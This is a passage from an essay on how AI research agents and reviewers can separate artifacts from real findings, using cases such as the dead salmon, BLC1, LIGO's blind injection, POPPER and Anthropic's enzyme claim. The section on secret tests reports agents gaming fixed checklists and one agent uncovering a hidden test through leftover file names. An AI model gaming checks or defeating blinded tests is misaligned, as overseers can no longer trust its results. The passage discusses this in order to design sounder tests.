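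A guest editor then turned 276 of the referees' criticisms into scripts and ran them on the authors' data. Of the 156 criticisms that the referees had called major, 77 overturned the paper's main conclusion, as did 24 of the 120 they had called minor. The referees had noticed many real problems but were poor at judging which ones mattered. The exact figures depend on whether the guest editor's scripts were right, but authors can inspect a script and run it themselves, which gives them more to work with than a referee's opinion.

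### Reviewers with the same blind spots

Maier notes that many of the agents shared blind spots because they ran on the same families of models. Adding more reviewers of the same kind helps surprisingly little. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of ρ, then averaging the scores of n reviewers reduces the error only as much as averaging this number of independent ones:

n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

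With a correlation of 0.4, ten reviewers are worth about 2.2 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 2.5.

Using models from different companies should make their errors less correlated. MoltJournal, a preprint server for agents, draws its reviewers from different model families where possible, according to *No. 036* (Torres, 2026), an issue of a newsletter about AI in science. Different models do sometimes disagree, as GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 did when they graded the same agents' papers. But they have probably learned from much of the same text, so their errors are unlikely to be fully independent. Giving agents different roles doesn't guarantee independence either. Torres also summarizes an account by Yue Shen, whose team in a protein-design competition used a separate agent as a reviewer. The reviewer helped, but it could still miss errors because the agents shared assumptions.

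A different model can also run the code instead of only reading the paper. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) had a reviewer from another model family rerun each study from its records before the first agent revised the paper. All five runs ended with a paper whose results others could recompute. Such a rerun protects against misreported numbers and some shared blind spots, but not against an artifact in the records.

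Reviewers and researchers can also lose their independence during a project. In controlled trials in the 936-agent study, agents who saw one another's scores clustered around an idea that led early instead of exploring others. If ten agents choose the same method after seeing the same high score, their agreement is not ten independent pieces of evidence that the method works.

### Self-correction and null results

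In the first laboratory of the 936-agent study, 20 of 62 agents publicly corrected their own claims before publication without waiting for a reviewer. They made 32 corrections in total, often within hours of posting the claims. This is encouraging, especially since other studies found that agents often notice a problem and keep their answer anyway. But Maier does not report how many claims needed correcting, so the 32 corrections could cover most of the errors or only a few.

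The agents also published many negative results. Once these earned the same credit as positive ones, other agents cited them just as often, and only 22.6 percent of all the studies reported support for their main hypothesis. Equal credit probably helped, because an agent rewarded equally either way has less reason to search for a striking finding. However, the study did not compare otherwise identical groups with and without the rule, so some of the negative results may reflect poor hypotheses.

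Equal credit did not stop agents from claiming too much. Of 552 abstracts that reported null results, 68 percent treated the lack of a significant effect as proof of no effect. Suppose a test detects a real effect only half the time and gives a false positive 5 percent of the time. A null result has a probability of 0.5 if the effect is real and 0.95 if it is not, so it only cuts the odds of a real effect roughly in half. More null results would strengthen the case against the effect if their errors were independent. But if a hundred agents use the same script, and a bug in it hides the effect, they can all make the same mistake and report that the effect does not exist.

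## Tests that separate an artifact from a real effect

If a hundred agents share a script with a bug that hides an effect, any one of them could expose the bug by adding an effect of known size to the data and checking whether the script detects it. The original null result isn't enough to reveal the bug, because a working script could also produce a null result if there were no effect. Scientists use several tests of this kind, which differ in the errors they expose and in how much of the work an agent can do alone.

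### Removing the supposed cause

The simplest test is to remove the supposed cause of the effect, change nothing else, and measure again. If the effect is still there, something else is producing it. Wood took the prism out of Blondlot's apparatus, and the observers still reported a spectrum. Whoever takes the reading should not know whether the supposed cause is present.

The test misses any artifact that disappears when the cause is removed. If one of Robin's drugs had brightened the beads only by adding acid, the beads would have dimmed again after the drug was removed, and the test would have wrongly supported the claim that the cells were swallowing more beads.

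When an agent experiments on software, it can delete one component and rerun the program. In a laboratory, it needs a person or a robot to do the equivalent. Some causes, such as conditions in the early universe, are impossible to remove.

### Negative controls and the dead salmon

A negative control applies the whole procedure to a subject in which the effect cannot occur. In 2009, American psychologists presented one for functional MRI, which tracks changes in blood oxygen as a sign of brain activity. The scanner divides the head into small blocks called voxels, and software tests each voxel for a difference between rest and a mental task.

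In *Neural Correlates of Interspecies Perspective Taking in the Post-Mortem Atlantic Salmon*, Bennett, Baird and colleagues describe scanning a dead salmon. They showed it 48 photographs of people in social situations and asked it to judge what each person was feeling. At a common threshold of p < 0.001, the analysis showed a cluster of active voxels in the salmon's brain cavity and another in its spinal column.

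A typical scan has about 130,000 voxels, so on average 130 of them will pass that threshold by chance. Researchers often required several neighboring voxels to pass together. This helps less than it seems to, because neighboring voxels have similar noise and the usual processing blurs them together, so false positives tend to cluster.

The remedy is to correct for the number of tests. The simplest way is to divide the acceptable error rate by that number, which here gives a threshold of 0.05/130,000, or about 4 × 10⁻⁷. Bennett and colleagues considered this too strict for voxels that resemble their neighbors, so they used two other methods. One limits the chance of any false positive in the scan to 5 percent, and the other limits the expected share of false positives among the voxels reported as active to 5 percent. Neither left any active voxels in the salmon, even with limits of 25 percent.

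Every major analysis program already included such corrections, but Bennett and colleagues found that only 60 to 75 percent of the relevant 2008 papers in five journals and 9 of 42 posters at a conference had used one. The salmon study later won an Ig Nobel Prize. In *IgNobel Prize in Neuroscience*, a Scientific American blogger credited it with changing how researchers think about these corrections.

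The corrections deal only with statistical fluctuations. If the projector had disturbed the scanner whenever a photograph appeared, the false signal could have survived any of them. A negative control tests only the steps it shares with the real experiment. The salmon was in the same scanner with the same projector, so it could have revealed that fault too. It could not reveal artifacts from breathing or head movement, because a dead fish does neither.

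Agents can run many negative controls on their own, such as shuffling the labels in a dataset or scoring a program that answers at random. It is harder to choose a control that resembles the real experiment closely enough to go wrong in the same way.

### Changing the instrument or the frequency

Another test is to measure the same thing with equipment that does not share the suspected fault. This is how Planck's measurements at a higher frequency exposed the dust in BICEP2's signal. The test can also reveal errors nobody has thought of, as long as the two instruments do not share them.

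Two instruments can differ less than they seem to. LIGO, the American gravitational-wave observatory, used to run two detectors side by side at Hanford in Washington State. They shared a vacuum system, so one disturbance could affect both. A signal in both was therefore weaker evidence than a signal detected both at Hanford and at LIGO's other site in Louisiana.

An agent can switch to another language model, write a second scoring script or download another laboratory's data. It can also keep the instrument and change the conditions, as in Eulig's regime-shift check. It cannot use another telescope without observing time, but existing data may already include other frequencies.

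### BLC1, a signal from the direction of Proxima Centauri

Such data explained a radio signal that had passed the removal test. On 29 April 2019, the Parkes telescope, which had also recorded the perytons, was observing Proxima Centauri, the star closest to the Sun. Astronomers were using the observations to study the star's flares, and a project called Breakthrough Listen was using them to look for signs of alien technology. The project found a signal near 982 megahertz that lasted about five hours. *A radio technosignature search towards Proxima Centauri resulting in a signal-of-interest* (Smith, 2021) called the signal, BLC1, one of the most compelling candidates to date.

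BLC1 was less than 4 hertz wide, and astronomers know of no natural source that produces such a narrow signal. Its frequency drifted slowly, as it would if the transmitter were on a rotating or orbiting planet. The telescope alternated between 30 minutes on the star and 5 minutes on other objects. The signal appeared in five of the observations of the star and in none of the others, apart from a faint, inconclusive trace in the last one.

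Sheikh, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis of the Breakthrough Listen signal of interest blc1*, first checked the obvious explanations. The equipment had worked normally, and no registered transmitter in Australia used the frequency. The short observations of other objects were about three times less sensitive, but they should still have picked up a signal this strong. The signal's drift did not match that of any car, aircraft, satellite or space probe the team considered, or of an asteroid that was within a degree of the star.

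The team observed the star again in November 2020 and for five days in spring 2021, using the same receiver, and found nothing near that frequency. This did not settle the question, because the transmitter could have stopped by then whether it was near another star or on Earth.

The decisive evidence that BLC1 was interference came from signals the search program had already rejected because they also appeared when the telescope pointed away from the star. When BLC1 appeared, 111 of these signals were drifting at the same rate as BLC1 in proportion to their frequency. When the team plotted them over the full five hours, 36 had the same shape as BLC1. Another search found 27 mirror images, whose frequencies fell as BLC1's rose.

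Electronic circuits can produce such families. When signals with frequencies f₁ and f₂ mix, they create new ones at

mf₁ + nf₂

where m and n are whole numbers, positive or negative. If f₁ drifts, every copy drifts with it, and copies with a negative m drift the opposite way. The gaps between BLC1 and three of its lookalikes were whole-number multiples of 2.000004 megahertz, which fits a common type of electronic clock. Archived data also contained fainter signals at 982 megahertz on five other days, and at least three of these were definitely interference. The team never identified the equipment responsible, but it had enough evidence to conclude that BLC1 came from Earth.

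BLC1 had passed the removal test because its brightness happened to vary in step with the telescope's schedule. Such a coincidence is less surprising among 64 similar signals. If each had a 2 percent chance of fading at all the right times, independently of the others, the chance of at least one doing so would be 1 − 0.98⁶⁴, or 73 percent. The program then picked out the signal that had faded at the right times, much as an agent may pick the most striking of many analyses.

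Sheikh and colleagues turned their investigation into a ten-step checklist. The first steps check the state of the instrument, fainter traces of the signal, known transmitters and possible motions. Later steps look for similar signals in archived data and at other frequencies, and the last calls for new observations with the same instrument and others. The team published the signal together with its explanation and never claimed a discovery. An agent could do most of the first nine steps from stored files and public records, but it would need a telescope to make the new observations.

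### Injecting a false signal

In a signal injection, someone adds a known signal to an experiment to see whether the analysis recovers it. LIGO and its European partner Virgo used a harder version of this test during their 2009–2010 observing run. A few members could add one or more signals, or none, without telling the analysts. They put the answer in an envelope to be opened after the analysis.

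On 16 September 2010 the detectors recorded a rising chirp, the pattern physicists expect when two black holes or neutron stars merge. According to the LIGO Scientific Collaboration's *“Blind injection” stress-tests LIGO and Virgo’s search for gravitational waves*, the analysts knew it might be an injection but treated it as real. They asked telescope operators to look for an afterglow in Canis Major, where the signal seemed to come from. They estimated that noise would produce such a coincidence about once in 7,000 years and found no instrumental fault that would explain it.

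The teams wrote a paper announcing the first direct detection of gravitational waves and voted unanimously that the evidence was good enough to publish. On 14 March 2011, they opened the envelope and learned that the signal was an injection.

The analysts had not made a mistake, since a good injection is supposed to look real. The exercise showed that they could find a signal and would not dismiss it, but testing whether they would reject an artifact would have required injecting something that resembled a fault.

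The analysis also suggested two black holes, although the signal represented a neutron star and a black hole, and it gave the wrong position in the sky. Both errors came from old software the injection team had used, which had an outdated model of the signal and the wrong sign for one detector. Once the analysts allowed for these bugs, they recovered the right values. If nobody had traced the discrepancy, the analysts might have tried to fix an analysis that was already working.

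Injecting a known signal tests only the steps after the point where it enters, and only for similar signals. Collins made the second point about the calibration pulses that Weber's critics used. Still, injections are one of the best checks on a null result, because they show whether the experiment could have detected such a signal.

Agents can easily inject effects into copies of their own data. The agents that plotted a "collapse" of self-improvement could have mixed in requests that any model would answer correctly. When the scores on those requests fell too, the agents would have had good reason to suspect the server. However, someone else has to make the injection if it is to be kept secret from the agent.

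### Analyzing blind

In a blind analysis, analysts settle their methods before they can see the result. They might work with a secret number added to every reading, or without knowing which patients received a drug. They choose what to exclude, fix the bugs they can find and write down the final procedure. Then they reveal the result and report it, whatever it is.

Blind analysis prevents people from stopping their search for errors once they get the answer they expect, as Einstein and de Haas did, and from choosing an analysis because its result is striking. It does not help with a faulty instrument. OPERA's physicists analyzed their neutrino data blind, and a loose cable still gave them the wrong speed.

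Freezing a method can help even without full blinding. In *Towards AI-Agent-Accelerated Research in High-Energy Physics* (2026), an agent built an analysis of simulated particle collisions and reproduced selected published values to within 2 percent. The comparison was not blind, because there were published values to match. But the results also differed systematically from reference values that left out detector effects, a shift nobody had set out to reproduce. The study investigated this shift with the analysis already frozen, so nobody could adjust the method to make it larger or smaller.

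Blinding an agent is easier in one respect than blinding a person, who cannot forget a result, because a laboratory can start a new copy of the agent that has never seen it. The laboratory still has to keep the hidden values out of the agent's files, since an instruction not to look may not be enough. Blinding also fails if the model can reproduce the published answer from its training.

### Refutation in sequence

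Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Hypothesis Validation with Agentic Sequential Falsifications*, describe how POPPER, the refutation system that Fa and Culjak cite, reaches a verdict:

1. A design agent reads the hypothesis and the names of the columns in the available data. It proposes something that should be false if the hypothesis is false. It cannot see the values, which is a form of blinding.
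2. A second model judges whether the proposed test is relevant, and rejects it if not.
3. An execution agent writes and runs the code and returns a p-value.
4. The system converts this into an e-value and multiplies it by the earlier ones.
5. If the product reaches a set threshold, the system accepts the hypothesis. Otherwise it runs another test, up to a limit.

With ordinary p-values, an agent that stopped at the first result below 0.1 in five independent tests would accept a false hypothesis 41 percent of the time. An e-value avoids the problem. It is a number that is never negative and that averages at most 1 when there is no effect. POPPER calculates it as

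e = κp^(κ − 1)

where κ is a constant between 0 and 1. The published examples fit κ = ½, which gives e = 1/(2√p). When there is no effect, p is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, and the average of 1/(2√p) over that range is exactly 1.

The e-value works like the payout of a fair bet against the claim that there is no effect. The agent starts with one dollar and stakes everything it has on each test. If there is no effect, it will have at most one dollar on average, no matter when it stops. Its chance of reaching ten dollars is therefore at most one in ten, since otherwise that average would exceed one dollar. For the same reason, POPPER's e-value threshold of 10 limits false positives to 10 percent.

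The guarantee holds only if each test is valid and relevant to the hypothesis. Huang and colleagues found that POPPER, running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had false positive rates of 8 to 10 percent on three collections of hypotheses and detected about 60 percent of the true ones. Without the relevance check, the false positive rate on one collection rose to 34 percent. With the smaller Claude 3.5 Haiku, it was 78 percent.

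These rates cover only errors due to chance, because the team created its false hypotheses by shuffling the columns of real data. Shuffling destroys every association between columns, including any that an artifact produced. If the original laboratory had processed all the sick patients' samples on a different machine, POPPER could mistake the difference between machines for an effect of the disease, and the rates measured on shuffled data would not include that error.

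#### The gene that passed

POPPER also accepted the false hypothesis that the gene RAB39A regulates interleukin-2, a protein that immune cells use to signal to one another. Huang and colleagues describe this case in detail.

| Round | Proposed test | p-value | e-value | Product so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do variants of RAB39A go with immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 0.0543 | 2.15 | 2.15 |
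| 2 | Does RAB39A bind to proteins that control interleukin-2? | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.07 |
| 3 | Do variants near RAB39A affect immune traits related to interleukin-2? | 2.81 × 10⁻¹³ | 943,000 | 1,010,000 |

The first two tests gave almost no support. The third proposal was reasonable and passed the relevance check, but the execution agent ran a different test. It looked up whether variants near RAB39A affect the activity of RAB39A itself in neutrophils, white blood cells that may not make interleukin-2. The variants do affect it, but that isn't evidence about interleukin-2. The system still multiplied this test's e-value into the overall score and accepted the hypothesis with a score 100,000 times the threshold.

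The arithmetic was correct. The system checked whether the proposed test was relevant, but not whether the code carried it out. A second agent that compared the code with the proposal might have caught the error. A negative control, such as running the same code on an unrelated protein, would have been better still. If the code also indicated that RAB39A regulates that protein, the original result could not be evidence about interleukin-2.

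A 10 percent false positive rate is also too high for screening hypotheses in bulk. If 100 of 10,000 hypotheses are true, POPPER would accept about 60 true ones and up to 990 false ones. Huang and colleagues warn against acting on accepted hypotheses as if they were true discoveries, and suggest stricter thresholds when there are many hypotheses. POPPER can run its tests without a person when the data already exist, so it is best suited to eliminating weak ideas before anyone pays for an experiment.

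### Which tests would have exposed which artifacts

In this table, "did" means that someone exposed or confirmed the fault with that kind of test. "Likely" is a judgment based on how the fault worked. Sequential refutation has no column because it is only as good as the tests it combines.

| Case | Remove the cause | Negative control | Change instrument, method or frequency | Inject a known signal | Analyze blind |
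|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| N-rays | Did | Likely | No | No | Did |
| Einstein and de Haas's ratio | No | No | Did | Unclear | Likely |
| Mesosomes | No | No | Did | No | No |
| Polywater | Did | Did | Did | No | No |
| OPERA's fast neutrinos | No | Did | Did | Did | No |
| BICEP2's dust | No | No | Did | No | No |
| Cancer microbes | Likely | Did | Did | No | No |
| A-Lab's new materials | No | Likely | Likely | No | No |
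| Sakana's useless kernels | Likely | Likely | Did | No | No |
| "Collapse" of self-improvement | Likely | Likely | Likely | Likely | No |
| BLC1 | No | No | Did | No | No |

Some entries fit their categories only loosely. For polywater, Rousseau replaced the ordinary hydrogen instead of removing it, and his sweat was the negative control. For OPERA, the injected signal was the timing pulse physicists sent through the fiber, and cosmic-ray muons were the negative control.

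Changing the instrument, method or frequency has the best record in the table, but the table overstates how reliable this test is because it includes only cases that someone eventually explained. An artifact that appears in every available instrument may still pass for a discovery. The change must also affect the source of the artifact, which OPERA's switch to short pulses did not.

Negative controls look especially useful for agents. They exposed, or probably would have exposed, all four faults in automated work, and an agent could have run each control on a computer. It could have trained the cancer classifiers on zeros, given the A-Lab's software an X-ray pattern from a known disordered compound, timed a kernel that does nothing, or tracked a model that was not changing. Blind analysis would have done little to expose these faults, since they did not depend on what anyone hoped to find.

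### What a dataset does not contain

An agent that received only OPERA's table of neutrino arrival times could not have found the loose cable. It would have needed the fiber's calibration records, and then someone in the tunnel to remeasure the delay. Similarly, the astronomers who explained the perytons needed a log from the observatory's interference monitor.

An agent needs the raw files because cleaning can remove the evidence that a signal is an artifact. Sheikh and colleagues note that projects could save storage by keeping only small excerpts around interesting signals. An agent with such an excerpt would have seen BLC1 without its 63 lookalikes. An agent also needs to know what people did to the data. If it searched LIGO's archive, it could rediscover the false signal injected in 2010, and it would need the list of injections to recognize it.

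In *Artifact-Centered Claim-Aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) propose a standard log for recording such things. Their title uses "artifact" in a different sense, for anything an agent produces or uses, such as a draft, a figure or a physical sample. Each claim in a paper would have its own entry, linked to the exact measurement that supports it and to the result of any check. The log would also keep rejected results and human interventions, and nobody could overwrite earlier entries. This would extend what the provenance checker of Alfaqeeh and colleagues does for single numbers. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that full adoption may not be feasible soon.

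More records help only if auditors can find the relevant evidence in them. In *DiscoveryAgent* (2026), language-model auditors checked 50 claims from each of three research agents. In one case, a report left out a warning that the agent had used the same data to choose a model and to evaluate it, and all three auditors missed the omission. The evidence was in the records but scattered across separate experiments. Ding and colleagues find that good record-keeping tools already exist, but that agents seldom use them in a way that lets outsiders check the agents' claims.

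An agent also needs permission to take a new measurement. If it has to ask a person, it should say in advance what result it expects if the effect is real and what result it expects if the effect is an artifact. The person can then judge whether the measurement is worth taking, and the agent cannot easily reinterpret the result afterwards.

### Keeping the tests secret

An agent may learn to satisfy a fixed checklist without finding more artifacts. If developers reward it for reporting a negative control, it can choose one that is sure to pass. This may happen without any intent to cheat, as when Claude Fable 5 relied on its own faulty checker.

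The best reply is to test agents with faults they do not know about. Someone can inject a false effect, or edit the data as Zhang and Li did, and see whether the agent's conclusion changes as it should. *DISCERN* (2026) takes this approach with 203 tasks in the life sciences, including datasets with planted defects and matching clean versions. Without the clean versions, an agent could do well by calling everything an artifact. LIGO's envelope served a similar purpose because it might have been empty, which would have meant that no one had injected a signal.

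Keeping a test like this secret takes some engineering. While Zhang and Li were developing theirs, one agent read an old file name stored inside a compressed file and discovered that they had swapped two genes. Some files also contained precomputed summaries that would still have shown the original evidence. Zhang and Li solved this by having the same program write every version, including the unedited one. LIGO relied on trust instead. In a document about its first real detection, in 2015, LIGO describes its injections as "only blind by convention", because any member willing to break the rules could have found them. An agent with broad access to files might find such injections without realizing there was a rule.

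Secret tests measure how an agent usually behaves, so passing them does not show that a particular discovery is real. They also cover only the kinds of fault that testers think to plant, and few people would have thought of OPERA's loose cable. Testers have to keep inventing new faults, because developers can train their agents on the old ones once they are public.

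## Publication rules, credit and the correction of errors

Testing for an artifact takes time, and a team that does it may lose the credit to one that does not. Suppose a surprising result is real with probability p. A team that announces it immediately gains C if it is real and loses L if it is an artifact. A team that tests first announces only real results, but there is a chance, s, that a rival will announce the discovery in the meantime. Announcing immediately pays if

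pC − (1 − p)L > p(1 − s)C

which simplifies to

L/C < ps/(1 − p)

If the result has an even chance of being real and the risk of losing the race is 20 percent, announcing early benefits the team unless the penalty for a mistake is more than a fifth of the reward for a discovery. If agents make everyone faster and the risk rises to 60 percent, the penalty has to exceed three fifths of the reward to discourage an early announcement.

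This calculation includes only the team's own gains and losses. Other laboratories are also harmed when they build on an artifact, as the researchers who reused the cancer microbiome data were. Two leaders of OPERA resigned after a fairly cautious announcement. An agent has no position to resign from, so any penalty has to fall on the people or company that ran it.

### Anthropic's enzyme system

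On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* that its Claude agents had made a discovery in molecular biology. The announcement, which also introduced the company's new biology laboratory, described the enzyme system as "autonomously discovered" and its pattern as reminiscent of CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a widely used gene-editing tool.

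*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes agents whose one instruction was to find new systems built around reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. The agents searched a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters. One agent planned and ran each task, and another reviewed it. In 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, they collected about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and filed 19 reports for people to read.

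One agent, reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme in a virus that infects bacteria, noted that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". Before reporting the find, it counted the copies, checked for similar known systems, and searched for earlier papers. The enzyme was already known, but according to Anthropic, its combination with a partner gene and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced repeats was new. Anthropic named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases.

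Nobody has shown the pattern to be an artifact, and there is some evidence that it is real. Anthropic's scientists found in the laboratory that the array produces a set of distinct short RNAs. In data that others had published on a *Staphylococcus* virus, these RNAs made up as much as 8 percent of the virus's RNA 15 minutes after infection. A mistake in assembling a DNA sequence could change the number of repeats, but it would hardly produce RNA in an infected cell.

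#### What the critics objected to

Biologists objected that nobody knew what the system did. Anthropic's team had not shown that the enzyme was active or that it worked on the short RNAs. According to *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026), a summary of an article in MIT Technology Review, the biologist Lucas Harrington wrote that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and the real discovery is working out what it does.

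This is a fair objection to the comparison with CRISPR, which is based on the layout of the DNA and not on anything the system has done. It is a weaker objection to the word "discovery". Bogen and Woodward argue that a stable pattern can be a phenomenon before anyone has explained it, and biologists first noticed CRISPR itself as an odd set of repeats.

Other researchers said they had made the discovery first. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a computational biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said his team had been studying the same enzymes for four years and had known about the repeats for more than a year. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Ran a Biology Lab for Months* (2026) reports that the team had nicknamed the systems "jumbotrons" but had published nothing about them. The team had also shared unpublished information with Claude while using it to write code and draft manuscripts, and Mestre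 worried that Anthropic had trained later models on that information. Seth Shipman, a bioengineer in San Francisco, said that many researchers knew about these systems.

Anthropic answered that it was "not aware of any previously published work describing the ART system". It said that Claude had not been trained on user transcripts and that the company's molecular biologists had no access to them. According to Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026), Mestre does not accuse the company of deliberately taking his work and says he cannot show that it did. He thinks it more likely that people gave the search more direction and prior knowledge than the word "autonomous" implies.

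Anthropic's statement and Mestre's main claim can both be true, because an agent that searches the literature cannot find work nobody has published. If the two groups found the pattern independently, their agreement is further evidence that it exists, though weaker evidence if both groups used the same public sequences. Mestre's complaint is therefore about credit and does not cast doubt on the pattern.

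Anthropic's documents differ on how much the agents did alone. As Bot Mutiny points out, the announcement described the scientists' role as only the initial prompt and the laboratory work. The technical report also states that nobody intervened in the search, but adds that in a later phase "the authors directed the analysis" while Claude wrote and ran the code. The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that Claude was mostly, but not entirely, responsible for finding the system.

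Anthropic gained publicity for its model and its laboratory within days, while outside biologists had to assess the claim. Mestre's team had waited and lost the chance to publish first. Researchers who saw this have a reason to announce their next anomaly sooner.

### Accepting a study before the results exist

Registered reports remove much of the reward for a striking result. Researchers send a journal their question, methods and planned analysis before they collect any data. Reviewers can ask for changes, and if they are satisfied, the journal promises to publish the study whatever the results. After the experiment, the reviewers check that the researchers followed the plan. The researchers can still run other analyses, but they have to label them as exploratory.

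Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 registered reports in psychology and 152 ordinary papers in *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021). The results supported the hypothesis in 31 of the registered reports (44 percent) and 146 of the ordinary papers (96 percent).

The figure of 96 percent is suspicious even without the comparison. If a test detects 80 percent of true effects, a field would get positive results only 80 percent of the time even if all its hypotheses were true. Psychologists must have been leaving out failed tests, adjusting their analyses until the results were positive, or running far more sensitive studies than they usually do. The size of the gap is harder to interpret, because researchers may choose registered reports for hypotheses they doubt, including disputed findings they want to replicate.

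The format would suit the next step in the work on ART, which is to test whether the enzyme works on the short RNAs. Reviewers could agree beforehand which outcome would count against the idea. The format would not have suited the search that found ART, because the agent noticed the repeats while looking at something else and no plan could have specified them in advance.

Agents also make it easier to cheat. If the data are already public, an agent can run the analysis in minutes, and its owner can then submit a plan for it, already knowing that it will succeed. To prevent this, a journal would have to require data that do not exist yet or that someone else is withholding. For the NHANES health survey, it could accept only plans that use data from the next release. This takes time, and journals have to publish some results that few people want to read.

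Registering an analysis in advance does not prevent errors caused by a faulty instrument. OPERA's physicists could have registered their whole analysis and still reported neutrinos travelling faster than light. Registered reports would help if reviewers demanded a negative control or a second instrument at the planning stage, when the researchers do not yet have a result to defend.

### Logs, code and the number of analyses

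Luo and colleagues recommend that journals require the logs and code behind an agent's paper. Each would expose different faults. The logs mostly helped their automated reviewer spot questionable choices, such as which experiments to report. The code helped further when the program did not do what the paper said.

The logs of the ART search would also help with the dispute over credit. They would show the agents' instructions and which papers the agents found, but not what the model had learned in training, so they would not settle Mestre's worry about his conversations.

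Somebody has to read the records, though. The search used 215.6 million tokens. At roughly three quarters of a word per token, a person reading 250 words a minute would need about 10,800 hours, or more than five working years. Much of the text is probably repetition, but reviewers will still have to sample the logs or have another model read them. Some logs contain patients' data or trade secrets, which a journal would have to keep confidential.

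A much shorter disclosure would be the number of analyses the agent ran. If an agent tests 3,564 candidates and keeps those with a p-value below 0.001, it should expect three or four to pass by chance. A reader who hears about only one of them cannot know this. Many findings by agents are statistical results of this kind, though the repeats beside the ART enzyme are not.

The count should come from the scaffold, which can record every run automatically. Even an accurate count is only a rough guide, because in Gunsilius and colleagues' experiments it depended on how much each agent happened to explore.

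### Rules on authorship and disclosure

Journals have mostly responded to AI by deciding who may be an author. Since 2023, Nature's journals have refused to list language models as authors, on the grounds that an author has to be accountable for the work. They ask researchers to describe their use of these models in the methods section.

The preprint server arXiv has a similar rule. In October 2025 its computer-science section stopped accepting review articles and position papers unless a journal or conference had already accepted them after peer review. The moderators said that language models had made such papers quick to produce and that many of those submitted were little more than annotated bibliographies. The rule saves the moderators time by relying on journal and conference reviewers, who are also short of time. It does not cover research papers, where measurement artifacts are more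 likely to appear.

The machine-learning conference ICLR adopted rules for its 2026 meeting that require authors to disclose their use of language models and make authors responsible for everything in their papers. The organizers can reject a paper without review if it breaks these rules.

Agents4Science, the 2025 conference that accepted the jailbreak paper by Trehan and Chopra's agents, required an AI system as the first author and had people state how much the system had contributed at each stage. This gives researchers no reason to hide an agent's work, and anyone studying such papers can identify them. But an AI system cannot take responsibility for a mistake, so the human coauthors still have to.

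Pennock (2026) argues in *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* that agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible. On this view, scientists who use agents must oversee them, disclose what they did and answer questions about the work.

The argument is convincing, but requiring a signature does not uncover errors such as a loose cable. If one person signs hundreds of papers a year, nobody should assume they have checked any of them. A better rule would require a named person to vouch for each main claim. For ART, one scientist could vouch for the DNA sequences, another for the laboratory tests and a third for the claim of novelty. This would limit how many claims a team could publish, a real disadvantage for productive teams, but it would also keep the number of claims closer to what people can check.

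Disclosure rules also depend on honesty. Luo and colleagues warn that unscrupulous researchers now have an incentive to submit agents' papers in bulk under their own names. Such people will not disclose this truthfully. Requiring researchers to submit logs is harder to evade, because faking convincing logs takes more work than making a false statement, though agents could reduce that work too.

### Paying for replication

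A funder could require anyone who announces a discovery to set aside money for an independent test of it. Nobody seems to have tried exactly this with agents, but a related experiment is under way. Asaria, Gandhi and Salomone (2026), in *A Society of Researchers*, describe Research City, a population of about ten thousand agents that share a limited computing budget. A few hundred lead projects and compete for grants. Some of these are "skeptics", who propose replications and stress tests and never exchange messages with the agents whose work they check.

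One group of agents, which the paper calls a lab, reported a small benefit from training a language model by enlarging a smaller trained one. It could not say whether the computing used to train the small model should count against the method. Another lab, which had no stake in the result, won a grant to rebuild the whole training process and count that computing against the enlarged model. It found an advantage more than twice as large, equivalent to saving about 30 percent of the computing. Other labs then tested the claim and did not all agree, so the person who runs the city has opened a new round of grants to settle it.

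The second lab used three random seeds for each method. The gap between the methods was nearly a hundred times larger than the differences among the runs without enlargement, so a statistical fluctuation is very unlikely. A systematic error is still possible, for example in the research software that all the labs use. The rebuilding was more useful than the seeds, because the second lab prepared its training text again and so did not inherit all of the first lab's choices.

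Asaria and colleagues have not yet compared this arrangement with other ways of organizing agents on the same budget, and no outsiders have reviewed the papers. Announcing a claim also does not trigger funding to test it. Replications compete with new projects for the same funds, so a claim can go untested if no skeptic proposes a test or the judges prefer other proposals.

Tying the budget to each announcement would solve that problem and make people more selective about what they announce. Anthropic's agents filed 19 reports, but the company announced one system, so it would have had to fund only one test. The cost would vary greatly between fields. Retraining a small language model may cost only as much as the original experiment, whereas checking OPERA's neutrinos required a second detector under the same mountain. In fields like that, the budget might have to go to a partial test, such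 as remeasuring the delay in the fiber. The team making the announcement should not choose who does the test.

### Credit for null results and for finding errors

The 936 agents published many negative results once these earned the same credit as positive ones. Research City does something similar by awarding grants before the results are known, so a lab that tests a claim and refutes it loses no money. The papers so far include one in which enlarging a model late in training left it unusable, and another in which a lab's own numerical prediction was wrong. Asaria and colleagues have not decided whether a well-executed negative result should count as a success in an agent's reputation, which could matter more to later grants.

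The details of such rules can change what agents look for. Asaria and colleagues mention another proposed system, MACC, that rewards successful reproductions. If "successful" means getting the same answer, agents will have a reason to agree with the original. Rewarding any competent attempt, whatever its result, would be safer.

Agents can produce thousands of null results with almost no effort, so a null result should earn credit only if the agent has shown, for example by injecting a known signal, that the experiment could have detected the effect.

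People who find errors have traditionally received little reward for it. Gihawi and colleagues had to recount the sequences from over a thousand samples, and a career built on such work would look less impressive than one built on discoveries. The ERROR program at the University of Bern, which started in 2024, pays reviewers to check influential papers and adds a bonus for any mistakes they find. Bonuses can attract trivial or false complaints, which would be a bigger problem if agents were the referees. A journal could limit such complaints by asking for each criticism as a script, like the guest editor's scripts in the 936-agent study, and paying only when the script changes a paper's conclusion.

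### How a false claim outlives its correction

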